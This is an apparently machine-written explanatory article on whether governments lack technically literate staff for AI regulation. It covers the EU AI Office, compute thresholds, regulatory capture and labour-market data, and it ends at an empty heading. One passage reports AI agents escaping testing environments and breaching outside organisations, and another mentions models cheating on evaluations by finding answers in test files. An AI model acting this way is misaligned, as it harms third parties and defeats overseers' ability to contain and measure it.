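# The shortage of technically literate staff for AI governance and policy

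## The jobs, the institutions and what a shortage would mean

AI governance is the work of making and applying rules for artificial intelligence through laws, technical standards, inspections, and agreements between states and companies. Much of it now concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and know far more about them than any government does. To narrow that gap, governments look for technically literate policy staff, people who work in or advise government and can judge technical claims about AI models for themselves, whether or not they do research. Academics, think tanks and officials have warned for several years that governments have too few of them.

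In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared policy documents from the EU, the US and China with the state of AI research. They argued, as many others have, that governments need technical expertise to set priorities, turn them into concrete rules and enforce those rules. They also admitted that there was little empirical evidence on how well prepared governments were. Many people believe there is a shortage, but there has been little measurement of it, partly because people use the word "shortage" to mean several different things.

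### Who employs these people

The public bodies in this field differ most in what they can do to a company that would rather not cooperate.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, evaluates advanced models, does safety research and shares what it learns with other governments. It can test models that developers give it access to, but it has no legal power to compel access or punish anyone.

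Its American counterpart sits in the Commerce Department and began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and turned its focus more towards the commercial potential of AI, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). By October 2026 it had another name, which is the title of its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The wording matches an executive order, described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. Under all its names CAISI has tested models by voluntary agreement with their developers, and like its counterpart it cannot compel or punish them.

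Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to act through its AI Office to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for testing, and order corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

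National authorities enforce the AI Act inside each EU member state. Every state must name at least two: a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify AI products, and a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Market surveillance authorities can test AI systems and demand documents about them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists the Act's maximum fines as €35 million or 7% of turnover for prohibited practices, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading an authority. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so national authorities will more often inspect a hiring tool or a medical product than a frontier model.

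### Four kinds of work

Someone has to write the technical definitions that decide whom a law covers. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications). The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model for serious risks and report incidents. A drafter who can estimate training computation can see which companies this threshold will cover. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the threshold, while training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over.

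It is harder to know what a measure of training scale misses. Citing the International AI Safety Report 2026, Xavier (2026) notes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that much recent progress came from work done after the main training run and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A definition based only on training scale is therefore likely to be incomplete. There was also no method, when Reuel and colleagues wrote, for checking from outside whether someone was training a large model.

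Aviation provides an example of the harm a bad risk classification can do. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the risks of MCAS, the flight-control software implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes. The software ended up in a low-risk category and escaped closer scrutiny. Limited resources and industry pressure also contributed, so the case does not prove that better engineers alone would have prevented the crashes.

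Checking a developer's answers is a different job, which the AI Office was doing at the end of 2026. That summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their testing environments and got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agent breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's model reached three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the Commission's inquiries. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission has said its first requests cover security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*,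 the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, and formal investigations could follow that month or in January.

Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online text of the AI Act, each request must specify the information, the deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. Those fines deter only if somebody in Brussels can tell an incomplete answer from a complete one. Suppose a developer writes that its agent ran in an isolated environment. The official reading this needs to ask which network connections the environment allowed, whether the agent could install software through them, who read the logs, and how long the company took to notice that something was wrong. None of that takes a doctorate. It takes some acquaintance with how such tests run in practice. (Whether the Act reaches these incidents at all is another matter. It exempts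 research, and lawyers disagree about how far the exemption stretches. An engineer cannot settle that.)

If the paperwork doesn't settle the question, the AI Office may test the model under Article 92 of the European Commission's text. To test whether a model can break into a company's network without help, for example, evaluators build a mock network with known weaknesses, give the model tools and a budget of computing time, and run it many times because its behaviour varies between attempts. They then read the transcripts to check whether the successes were real, since the model may have found the answer in the test files. This problem is familiar enough that NIST has published a CAISI research post on cheating in agent evaluations. The evaluators must also decide what the failures mean, since the model may lack the skill or the testers may have given it poor tools.

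Public officials need the same kind of knowledge to get access to models. Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission can ask for access to a model's weights (the trained parameters), its source code and the machines that host it, and for the ability to change the model's internal state during a test. It can also make a company switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. But each decision must specify the technical means and conditions of access, so someone on the public side has to write that specification and know what testers cannot learn through the ordinary interface.

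The last job is briefing legislators. If a committee were voting tomorrow on an amendment to raise the 10²⁵ threshold tenfold, an adviser might have one page to explain which models would no longer be covered, how certain that is, and what the companies and their critics each stand to gain. Much of this work is institutional rather than technical. The European Parliamentary Research Service, for instance, compares the AI Act's enforcement system with that of EU data protection law so that members can see who is responsible for what. The technical part is knowing how far a claim can be relied on. Xavier notes that leading models excel in difficult fields but still fail at some kinds of counting and spatial reasoning, so a legislator who hears only the benchmark score will get the wrong idea of what they can do.

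### How much skill each job takes

These jobs require three levels of technical skill. The most basic is critical reading, which means identifying what a developer's technical report leaves out, which of its claims rest on evidence, and what to ask next. Designing and running tests is harder because it requires working software and a sense of how experiments go wrong. The most advanced is original research, which means inventing a method where none exists.

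| Work | Level it needs from day to day | When it needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a technical definition | Critical reading | Research, if nobody has a good measure of the thing the law is after |
| Checking a developer's answer | Critical reading | Test design, if the company relies on its own test results |
| Building and running an evaluation | Designing and running tests | Research, if no test exists for the risk |
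| Briefing a legislator | Critical reading | Seldom; a call to a specialist will usually do |

The need for research is real. Reuel and colleagues cited a 2023 review which found that no evaluations existed yet for a wide range of risks, and that experts doubted how well the existing ones measured what they were meant to.

Governments can get some of this expertise from outside. The AI Office draws on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as its Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. But outside help has limits. When the Commission appoints outside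 evaluators, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous twelve months, and people who know frontier models well have often worked for the companies that make them. Private auditors were still scarce when Reuel and colleagues surveyed the field. Standards bodies can also help, but they rely heavily on industry experts, which creates a risk of regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. An office that commissions outside research also still needs someone who can read the results critically.

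### Three things people call a shortage

A government may lack technical staff because too few qualified people exist. A sign of this is that posts stay empty at any salary the government could feasibly offer, and other employers struggle to fill similar ones. Raising pay in one ministry would then mostly draw people from another. The remedy is to train more people through degrees or fellowships, or to retrain existing officials, which takes years.

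A shortage can also mean that suitable people exist but something keeps them out of the jobs. Public bodies usually pay salaries set by fixed grades, which fall well below what AI companies offer. Hiring may take many months, a post may be open only to citizens or to people who can get a security clearance, or the job may be in a city where the candidate does not want to live. In these cases, candidates apply but then withdraw or prove ineligible, so training more of them would help little. The remedy is to change the terms: exemptions from the fixed grades, quicker hiring, remote work, or tours of duty, in which someone whose career lies elsewhere serves in government for a limited period. A government can also place the work outside the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research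 centre on the ground that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth that the Commerce Department's tasks require.

The remaining possibility is that nobody has created or funded the posts, in which case the remedy is a budget line or a statute. EU member states are the clearest example. They are legally required to have enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data and cybersecurity, among other subjects, according to the European Commission's *Article 70* page. Yet *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, most states were behind schedule in naming their authorities, which cannot recruit engineers until they exist. When enforcement began a year later, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the AI Office was recruiting, so at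 least some posts existed there.

These diagnoses can be hard to tell apart. A ministry that expects no good applicants at its pay grades may never ask for the posts, so a pay problem looks from outside like a lack of vacancies. The diagnosis also depends on how far one thinks public pay could feasibly rise, because some of the people who seem not to exist would probably appear if a government could match the salaries of AI companies. The answer may also vary with the level of skill. A country could have plenty of people who can read technical work critically and almost nobody able to run a serious evaluation.

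Reuel and colleagues cite a much-quoted set of 2017 data in which fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the US went into government, against more than 65% into the private sector and over 25% into academia. Low pay, slow hiring or a lack of posts could each explain the low government share. The data also cover only people with doctorates, which most of the work described above does not require.

### What the evidence can show

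Theory can explain how a regulator without experts would go wrong, but it cannot be used to estimate how many experts are missing. Job advertisements and interviews with employers are more useful for that, although they cover only work that somebody has already thought of hiring for, and so largely omit posts that no government has created. Surveys can establish that machine-learning researchers and policy professionals see AI differently, but not whether involving a researcher would have changed a decision.

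Comparing AISI with the AI Office can show which pay and hiring rules go with successful recruitment, but the two also differ in location, mandate and legal power, and two cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences from those of the rules. Following one office over time removes some of these differences. However, CAISI's purpose changed along with its name in 2025, so a change in its output may not be due to a change in its staff.

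Compliance records from EU member states are the firmest evidence on missing posts because they give dates and headcounts that can be checked against a legal duty. They show much less about whether the people in those posts can do the work. International indices cover more countries in less detail. Xavier, discussing the OECD's index of national AI policies, warns that comparable data are limited and that indicators do not give a full picture of how well a country governs. Case studies give more detail, but usually on countries chosen for a particular reason, which may not be typical.

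Fellowship programmes can report how many of their fellows went on to work in government, but some would have done so anyway, and without a comparison group nobody knows how many. Legislative records can show what technical advice members had before a vote and what they did next, but seldom why they did it.

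## Theory: what governments lose without technical staff

AI developers know more about their systems than governments do, and this kind of information asymmetry exists in every regulated industry. A government can reduce it only by asking questions, reading the answers and checking them, all of which are harder for people who have never trained or tested a model.

### Asking, reading and checking

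The EU relies heavily on what developers report about their own AI systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that regulators do not have to approve AI systems before they go on sale. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, the provider of a highly capable model submits a framework for handling risks and, by the time of release, a report on its tests and safeguards. The Code lets providers choose the measures they consider "appropriate" and asks them to justify their choice. Someone at the AI Office therefore has to read the justification and judge whether it is good, rather than just check the measures against a list.

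Suppose a company reports that its model solved 20% of the tasks in a hacking test, and that it therefore rates the risk as low. The company has the logs, the earlier runs and the settings it tried and dropped. An official who has run such tests will ask how many attempts the model had at each task, how much computing time it got, which tools it could use, and whether the testers used the finished model or an earlier version. The computing budget alone can change the result. Gardhouse and colleagues cite AISI work on cyber tasks in which models succeeded more often with larger budgets. An official who has never run a test is more likely to ask only whether an expert reviewed the results, and to accept a truthful yes as enough.

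The company then replies with the budget and the average score. Everything in the reply is true, so it is hard to see that it is incomplete. Anyone who has run an evaluation knows that it also produces transcripts, failed runs and a spread of scores, and will notice that they are missing. Someone without that experience can only compare the reply with the question, and if the question was poor, the reply will look complete. Overwhelming regulators with complex information works too. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes firms that do this as well as firms that share only selected information.

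Checking a company's test result is the most expensive step because it means repeating the test with a larger budget, which requires access to the model, working software and a lot of computing power. Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear guidance in the AI Act on where the AI Office should get that computing power. If nobody in the agency can run the test, the agency must either take the company's word or pay someone else to run it.

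A weakness at any step limits what the others can achieve. If an official has a 50% chance of asking the right question, a 50% chance of noticing the gap in the reply and a 50% chance of getting a sound check done, the problem comes to light one time in eight. Perfect testing facilities would raise that only to one in four. (In practice the chances are linked, because people who ask good questions tend to read answers well.)

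Hiring cannot give governments all the information they need, though. Even an excellent engineer at CAISI sees only what a developer agrees to show. Sometimes nobody has all the information. When an AI agent does damage, the cause may lie in the model, in another firm's tool or in the setting where a customer used it, and the records may be spread across several companies, so even the developer's engineers may have to guess.

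### How dependence can become capture

A regulator that cannot check what firms tell it has to rely on them, which is one route to regulatory capture. Frontier AI combines rapid innovation, information asymmetry and concentrated resources, all of which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists as conditions that make capture more likely.

Material capture works through money and jobs: campaign donations, lobbying, and the revolving door, in which people move between a regulator and the industry it oversees. Von Knebel's examples include the US Telecommunications Act of 1996, which relaxed the limits on media ownership. Large telecom companies spent over $50 million lobbying Congress while it was writing the law. More engineers at the regulator would have done little to counter this lobbying, because technical staff help much more against bad information than against pressure on the politicians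 who write the law.

Cultural capture is less visible and needs no payment. Officials may come to see people in the industry as members of their own group, defer to them because of their status, or feel loyal to people they have worked with for years. In AI, officials and company researchers may have studied in the same departments and still go to the same conferences. Status probably matters most where expertise is lacking, because officials who cannot judge an argument tend to rely on the standing of the person making it. But technical staff can be captured too, since they may share the industry's assumptions about which risks are serious. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) treats this kind of intellectual or ideological dominance as a distinct form of capture.

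There is less evidence that companies capture AI policy by flooding regulators with technical material, at least in public. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US federal consultations and proposed rules about AI, using language models to extract the sources that commenters cited. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups did, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, but the study excluded reports attached as supporting material, where a company might put its own technical data, and it did not cover private meetings. It also did not measure whether regulators acted on what they received. Earlier research on US rulemaking, which the paper reviews, found that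 well-resourced businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules.

Industries other than AI could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator, points out that AI threatens the interests of lawyers, media companies, healthcare and education. Any of these could press a regulator to keep AI out of their business. An official who understands the technology would be better able to judge their claims too.

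### The dilemma of hiring from AI companies

Hiring people who learned their trade at AI companies makes a regulator better informed, but these people may own shares in those companies, have friends there and hope to go back.

The evidence on whether this leads to capture is mixed. Von Knebel cites studies in which firms preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, which would give officials a reason to be competent and independent. The prospect of a later job in industry can also encourage them to acquire expertise. Other evidence shows that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry in their final year in office. Both findings could be true if officials build a reputation for toughness early in their terms and are tempted to favor industry near the end. AI regulators are too new to have provided much evidence.

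The usual safeguards against conflicts of interest make technical staff harder to recruit or limit the work they can do. A cooling-off period, which bars officials from industry jobs for a while after they leave, makes it harder for them to trade favors for a future job. But it also narrows their career options, so some good candidates will never apply. Recusal, which keeps officials away from cases involving a former employer, works well in an industry with hundreds of firms. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a former OpenAI employee who can't work on OpenAI cases is excluded from a large part of the work. Requiring recruits to sell their shares removes a direct financial interest, but adds to what may already be a large pay cut.

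Short secondments avoid some of these drawbacks, but the knowledge may leave with the person. Von Knebel warns that temporary expertise can increase a regulator's dependence if it does not build its own. These rules also do little about cultural capture, since people who sell their shares may still keep their assumptions. Recruiting from a mix of rival companies, universities and non-profits should help more, although academics and non-profit staff may depend on funders with their own views.

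Regulators that leave technical posts empty rely more on the firms they oversee for information, and sometimes for staff. A regulator that hires nobody from industry, and has no other source of expertise, may be formally independent yet still get most of its facts from the companies. This is a reasonable argument for hiring from industry, but only with safeguards.

### A worked example: the computation threshold

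A legal threshold for training computation looks like a simple rule, but a drafter needs several technical facts to see what it covers. The rule of thumb from the previous section is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting the steps. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

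Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the size of the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is almost four times 10²⁵, the threshold at which the EU counts a model as high-impact. It is well below 10²⁶, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report to the US government, until President Trump revoked the order in 2025. With the same number of parameters, the model would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the American threshold.

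A regulator can check the number of operations a company declares for a training run by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached in practice. On Nvidia H100 chips running at half their top speed, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations take about 21 million chip-hours, or roughly eight weeks on 16,000 chips. If a company had used that many chip-hours on a single run but declared only 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the regulator would have reason to ask for an explanation.

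The Commission's guidelines on these rules, adopted in July 2025 according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), allow a 30% margin of error in the estimate. An error of that size would not move the model above across either threshold, but it could move a model at 9 × 10²⁴ across one. The formula also assumes that every parameter helps process every token, while many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. For a model that has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, putting the total into the formula overstates the computation twentyfold.

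A careful generalist could learn all this in an afternoon, but would find it harder to notice when a correct figure no longer reliably indicates what a model can do.

One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model (the "student") to imitate a large one (the "teacher"). The student can inherit much of the teacher's performance, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), so the amount of computation used to train it is a weaker guide to its abilities. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, a fourteenth of the EU threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers need not count the computation used to train the teacher. They do have to count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. But if a teacher with 405 billion parameters wrote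 a trillion tokens for the student, that would add only about 8.1 × 10²³ operations, for a total of less than a sixth of the threshold.

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem because it can improve a model a lot with little extra computation. The model attempts tasks, such as programming problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A model that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations in its main training run could become much better at writing software with another 5 × 10²³ operations of reinforcement learning and still stay below the EU threshold. The recent gains that Xavier describes, which came from outside the main training run, have been largest in mathematics, software engineering and scientific reasoning.

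The training figure excludes computation at the time of use, and neither the AI Act's threshold nor the American one counted it. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts and the user can check the answers. If the attempts are independent, 100 tries give about a 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Real attempts often repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, as an illustration, that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in a model that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer.

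A drafter who knows these facts might still choose a computation threshold, because developers can estimate training computation before a model exists but can't test its abilities until afterward. Ansari concludes that thresholds are useful for a first screening but insufficient on their own. The threshold's weaknesses therefore do not prove that its drafters were ignorant, but someone has to keep checking whether it still works. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as high-impact, but only if someone in the AI Office recognizes that the designation is warranted.

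### Why not buy the expertise?

Ministers and senior officials oversee medicines and aircraft without knowing how to make them, because they can commission people who do. A government might therefore need only a good list of AI experts and the money to pay them.

Medicines and aviation are not very good examples of this. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs itself and also uses advisory committees. The Federal Aviation Administration employs engineers but also let Boeing certify much of its own work, which von Knebel counts among the causes of the 737 crashes.

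The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects companies that run nuclear sites to be an "intelligent customer" for any work they contract out. Its guide for inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), says they must know when they need the work, specify it, set standards for it, supervise it and judge the result. According to ONR, decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to problems in building the Flamanville and Olkiluoto nuclear power stations, to the 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot and to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion.

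That guide applies to the companies, not the regulator. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asks much the same of regulators. It says they should have at least enough competence in every function to formulate requests for technical advice and to understand and evaluate the advice they receive.

If an AI regulator hires a contractor just to find out whether a model is dangerous, the contractor has to decide what "dangerous" means. An intelligent customer would specify the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and what counts as success, and insist on receiving the transcripts. If the contractor then reported finding no dangerous capability, the customer could tell how thorough the search had been.

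How much skill this takes is debatable. Human Factors 101's *The “Intelligent Customer”* proposes a demanding standard, that the customer could do the work itself if the contractor disappeared. By that standard, an AI regulator would need people who can build and run evaluations. The IAEA's minimum is closer to critical reading, with enough experience of testing to write a good specification. AI regulators probably need more than that minimum for now, because the market they would be buying from is immature. In its guidelines, the Commission expects outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first, so a buyer cannot yet rely on an agreed standard to judge the work.

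Buying expertise can still reduce the number of technical staff a government needs. Those staff do not all have to be permanent civil servants. ONR accepts secondees and contractors as part of a company's core capability if they work inside the company. An agency that contracts out most of its testing might need only a small team, provided the team can tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

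## Labour-market data and interviews with employers

Even a government that needs only a small technical team has to compete for staff with companies, universities and other governments. If qualified people were scarce, economists would expect wages and employment in the field to rise quickly together, especially in jobs that take years of training. Researchers who looked for this pattern among AI workers in the US found it in only one of the five occupations they examined.

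### The Georgetown study and later data

Diana Gehlhaus and Ilya Rahkovsky published this work in April 2021 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They defined the AI workforce as 54 technical and non-technical occupations, which accounted for about 9% of employed Americans in 2019. According to Murdick, in *The U.S. AI Workforce*, they combined Census Bureau survey data with federal employment projections and job postings from Burning Glass and LinkedIn.

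Labour-market conditions diverged across the five occupations studied closely between 2015 and 2019. Employment and wages grew so fast for computer and information research scientists that demand probably exceeded supply. Demand for software developers and data scientists was also high, but universities seemed to be producing enough graduates to meet it. Gehlhaus wrote in *The reality of America's AI talent shortages*, published in The Hill, that computer science and engineering had added more than 200,000 new graduates between 2015 and 2018. There was no sign of a shortage of project managers or user-experience designers.

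Tech Brew's *The perceived AI “talent gap” may not be so big or urgent* (2021) summarised this as little evidence of a massive, urgent skills gap. CSET was more careful and did not state outright whether any shortage existed. CSET's October 2021 follow-up, *U.S. AI Workforce Policy Recommendations*, describes the evidence on developers and data scientists as mixed.

David Autor, an economist at MIT, told Tech Brew that every hot new field sets off a scramble for talent, but that most AI tools don't take years to learn, unlike surgery or nuclear engineering, where the supply of workers lags demand by five to ten years. Reading a developer's safety report critically is the kind of skill Autor had in mind, one that a capable person can learn fairly quickly, while inventing a new evaluation method requires training closer to a surgeon's.

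The data are old, though, and CSET has since replaced the very broad definition behind them. Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, counted only jobs that contribute directly to building AI systems. Experts labelled 1,023 job postings by hand, and the researchers used these to build a classifier that considers a posting's duties as well as its title. They ran it on US postings from January 2010 to February 2026 and estimate that about 519,000 people in the US were developing AI in March 2026. The old definition gives nearly 28 million, so about 98% of the people it counts do not build AI.

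This makes the pool look much smaller, but it does not show that the pool is too small. Employers posted 331,445 of these jobs in 2025, or nearly two for every three people already doing the work, but many postings were presumably to replace people who had left for another job of the same kind. Rathinam and Kinoshita did not test for a shortage. They also estimated the headcount by assuming that AI development makes up the same share of an occupation's staff as of its job postings.

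Growth has slowed for research scientists, the one occupation that looked scarce in 2021. According to Data USA's *Computer and information research scientists*, the US had 28,967 of them in 2023, with an average salary of $134,462, and 29,142 in 2024, with an average salary of $138,599. Their number rose by 0.6%, and their pay rose by 3.1%, roughly in line with inflation. One year of data on a small occupation is noisy, and a group with this average salary clearly contains few people who train frontier models. The figures therefore weaken the case for a general shortage of research scientists, but they offer little evidence about the people AISI or the AI Office would most like to hire.

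The supply of technically trained people has grown at less advanced levels. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics on the field, reports that the number of US master's graduates in AI software subjects rose 82% between 2022 and 2024. Employment among the youngest software developers has fallen since 2024. A government that wants people who can read technical claims critically, and is willing to train them in policy, can probably hire them more easily now than in 2021.

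An increase in advertisements for "AI governance" jobs is poor evidence that governments have created posts or that more people can test a frontier model. Most of the advertisements are probably for compliance staff in ordinary companies, who keep track of the AI tools their employer uses, check them against the law and write internal policies. Verdict, for example, lists AI governance leads among the technical specialists that enterprises struggle to find, alongside AI engineers and architects. Some people in these jobs would do well at a national authority.

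### Where new PhDs go

In May 2023 Daniel Ho, a professor at Stanford, told a US Senate committee about the lack of technical leadership in government. In its report on the hearing, Federal Times cited a statistic from that year's AI Index that less than 2% of AI PhDs went into government. The latest figure is almost the same, with 1.96% of new AI PhDs in the US and Canada taking government jobs in 2024, while 63% went into industry and 32% into academia.

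Stanford HAI describes this as a gradual increase from a low of 0.7% in 2021, but the numbers are very small. Subtracting the graduates who went into industry and academia from the yearly totals leaves two people in 2021 and nine in 2024. An agency that hired five more graduates would have raised the share by one percentage point.

Since 2022, almost all the growth in new AI PhDs has gone to academia, where the number taking jobs rose from 79 to 145. Universities seldom pay what AI companies do, so a growing number of these graduates either accept a salary that a government could match or have no better offer. This is some evidence against the idea that industry hires all new AI PhDs.

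The size of the candidate pool also depends on which degrees count. The survey behind these figures covers only about 460 new AI PhDs in 2024, whereas US universities awarded about 6,000 doctorates that year in subjects related to AI software, including applied mathematics. An office that would consider an applied mathematician therefore has a pool about thirteen times as large. However, 55% of the people who earned those doctorates were not US residents and would be ineligible for many federal jobs. The survey also leaves out people who join a government after some years at a company, whom a testing body may want most.

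### How small is Europe's pool?

The EU AI Office can hire only EU citizens. In autumn 2025 Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the European think tank interface, told the AI news site Transformer that the pool of European nationals with AI expertise was "very small". Pal added that many of these experts move to the US for higher pay or would rather live in cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam than in Brussels (*Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*).

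Pal's own research gives this some support. *Solving Europe's AI talent equation* (Pal, Schneider and Nurski, 2025) sorted workers and vacancies into three levels: people who are merely familiar with AI, software and data professionals who use basic methods, and researchers and engineers who work on advanced AI. The data on workers came from online professional profiles, and the data on vacancies came from job advertisements across the EU, the UK, Norway and Switzerland. The advanced level made up 24% of AI vacancies but only 15% of AI talent. There was roughly one candidate per vacancy at the middle level in many countries, but fewer than one candidate for every two vacancies at the advanced level.

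Pal and colleagues warn that this ratio cannot be used to measure a shortage, because some of the people counted are not looking for a job and some vacancies were not open for the whole period. By the same measure, people who are merely familiar with AI are also in short supply, at 29% of vacancies and 22% of talent. Reaching that level takes little training, so part of the gap may come from differences between how employers write advertisements and how people describe themselves online.

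The number of EU citizens who are AI researchers or engineers is also larger than "very small" suggests. *Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026) counts more than 17,000 AI researchers and engineers in Germany alone. About half of all AI workers in Germany took their first degree there. If the same is true of the researchers and engineers, about 8,500 of them did so. Some of these are not EU citizens, but the estimate also omits every EU citizen who trained or works outside Germany. When Pal spoke to Transformer, the AI Office was planning to recruit 35 people by the end of the year.

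Pal's remark makes more sense if it refers only to people who have trained or tested frontier models, hold an EU passport and would live in Brussels. These data don't include a count of this group. The wider pool is growing. According to the European Commission's *Shaping and strengthening European AI talent*, the number of people in the EU who work in AI or use AI skills in other jobs more than doubled between 2016 and 2023, to 0.41% of the workforce. Pal and colleagues also find that more AI workers are now moving from the US to Europe than the other way, for the first time in years.

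### What a pay gap can and cannot show

Public bodies pay far less than AI companies. The UK range in the table below comes from a UK AISI job advertisement, *Research Engineer*, and the EU range comes from Transformer. The American figure is the top of GS-15, the highest grade on the pay scale that covers most federal staff. The company figures come from Levels.fyi, a website that collects salary reports, as cited by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. They wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, to argue for more federal spending on technical hiring, so they had a reason to pick a striking comparison.

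| Employer and job | Annual pay | Date | What to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, research engineer | £65,000 to £145,000 (about $88,000 to $196,000) | June 2026 | Below senior leadership; includes a technical allowance |
| EU AI Office, recent postings | $55,000 to $120,000 | Autumn 2025 | EU staff pay very little tax |
| US government, top GS-15 step | $195,200 | 2025 | Rose to $197,200 in January 2026 |
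| AI companies, median software engineer | Over $500,000 | March 2026 | Usually includes shares |
| Leading AI companies, technical staff | $1 million or more is common | Autumn 2025 | A few packages reach hundreds of millions |

(Dollar figures for AISI use a rate of $1.35 to the pound.) The top AISI salary is almost the same as the American ceiling and has not risen since at least spring 2025, when JobLeads' *Research Engineer- Control Team* listed the same £145,000 limit. Bonuses can take a federal employee somewhat higher, but total pay normally stops at the top of the scale for senior executives. That limit is $253,100 in 2026, according to the federal personnel office (OPM, *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*, 2026), and is about half the company median.

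A pay gap this wide does not prove that qualified people are scarce. In a hypothetical market, 1,000 people can run a serious evaluation. AI companies employ 300 of them at $500,000, and universities employ the other 700 at $100,000. A regulator offering $150,000 would pay $350,000 less than the companies but could still easily fill ten posts. If only 300 such people existed and all of them worked at companies for $200,000, the gap would shrink to $50,000, but the regulator might find nobody to hire.

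Government pay should be compared with pay in the next best job open to the people a government could realistically hire, and for many of them that job is not at OpenAI. Transformer describes the AI Office's salaries as decent by academic standards. In The Hill, Gehlhaus lists below-market pay as one cause of purely local shortages, along with poor hiring practices and people's preferences about where to live.

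Counting the people who apply at the existing salary is a better test of a shortage. The US government's Tech Force places technologists in federal agencies for one or two years, in cohorts of 1,000. According to Salvador and colleagues, more than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month after it was announced, or more than 35 for each place. But expressing interest takes little effort, and the programme covers technical work in general, so only a small fraction of these people may be able to judge a frontier model. UK AISI's *Careers* page showed no open technical roles in November 2026. Either AISI had filled the posts it could afford or it had stopped hiring for some other reason, but in both cases it had no advertised technical jobs left to fill.

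Pay can also change the mix of applicants without much changing their number. A government that offers $150,000 may get many applications from academics and early-career engineers but none from people who have led a frontier training run. Those few really could earn a seven-figure salary instead. A pay gap is therefore much better evidence of a problem at the research level than at the level of critical reading.

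### A hypothetical pool of 1,000 people

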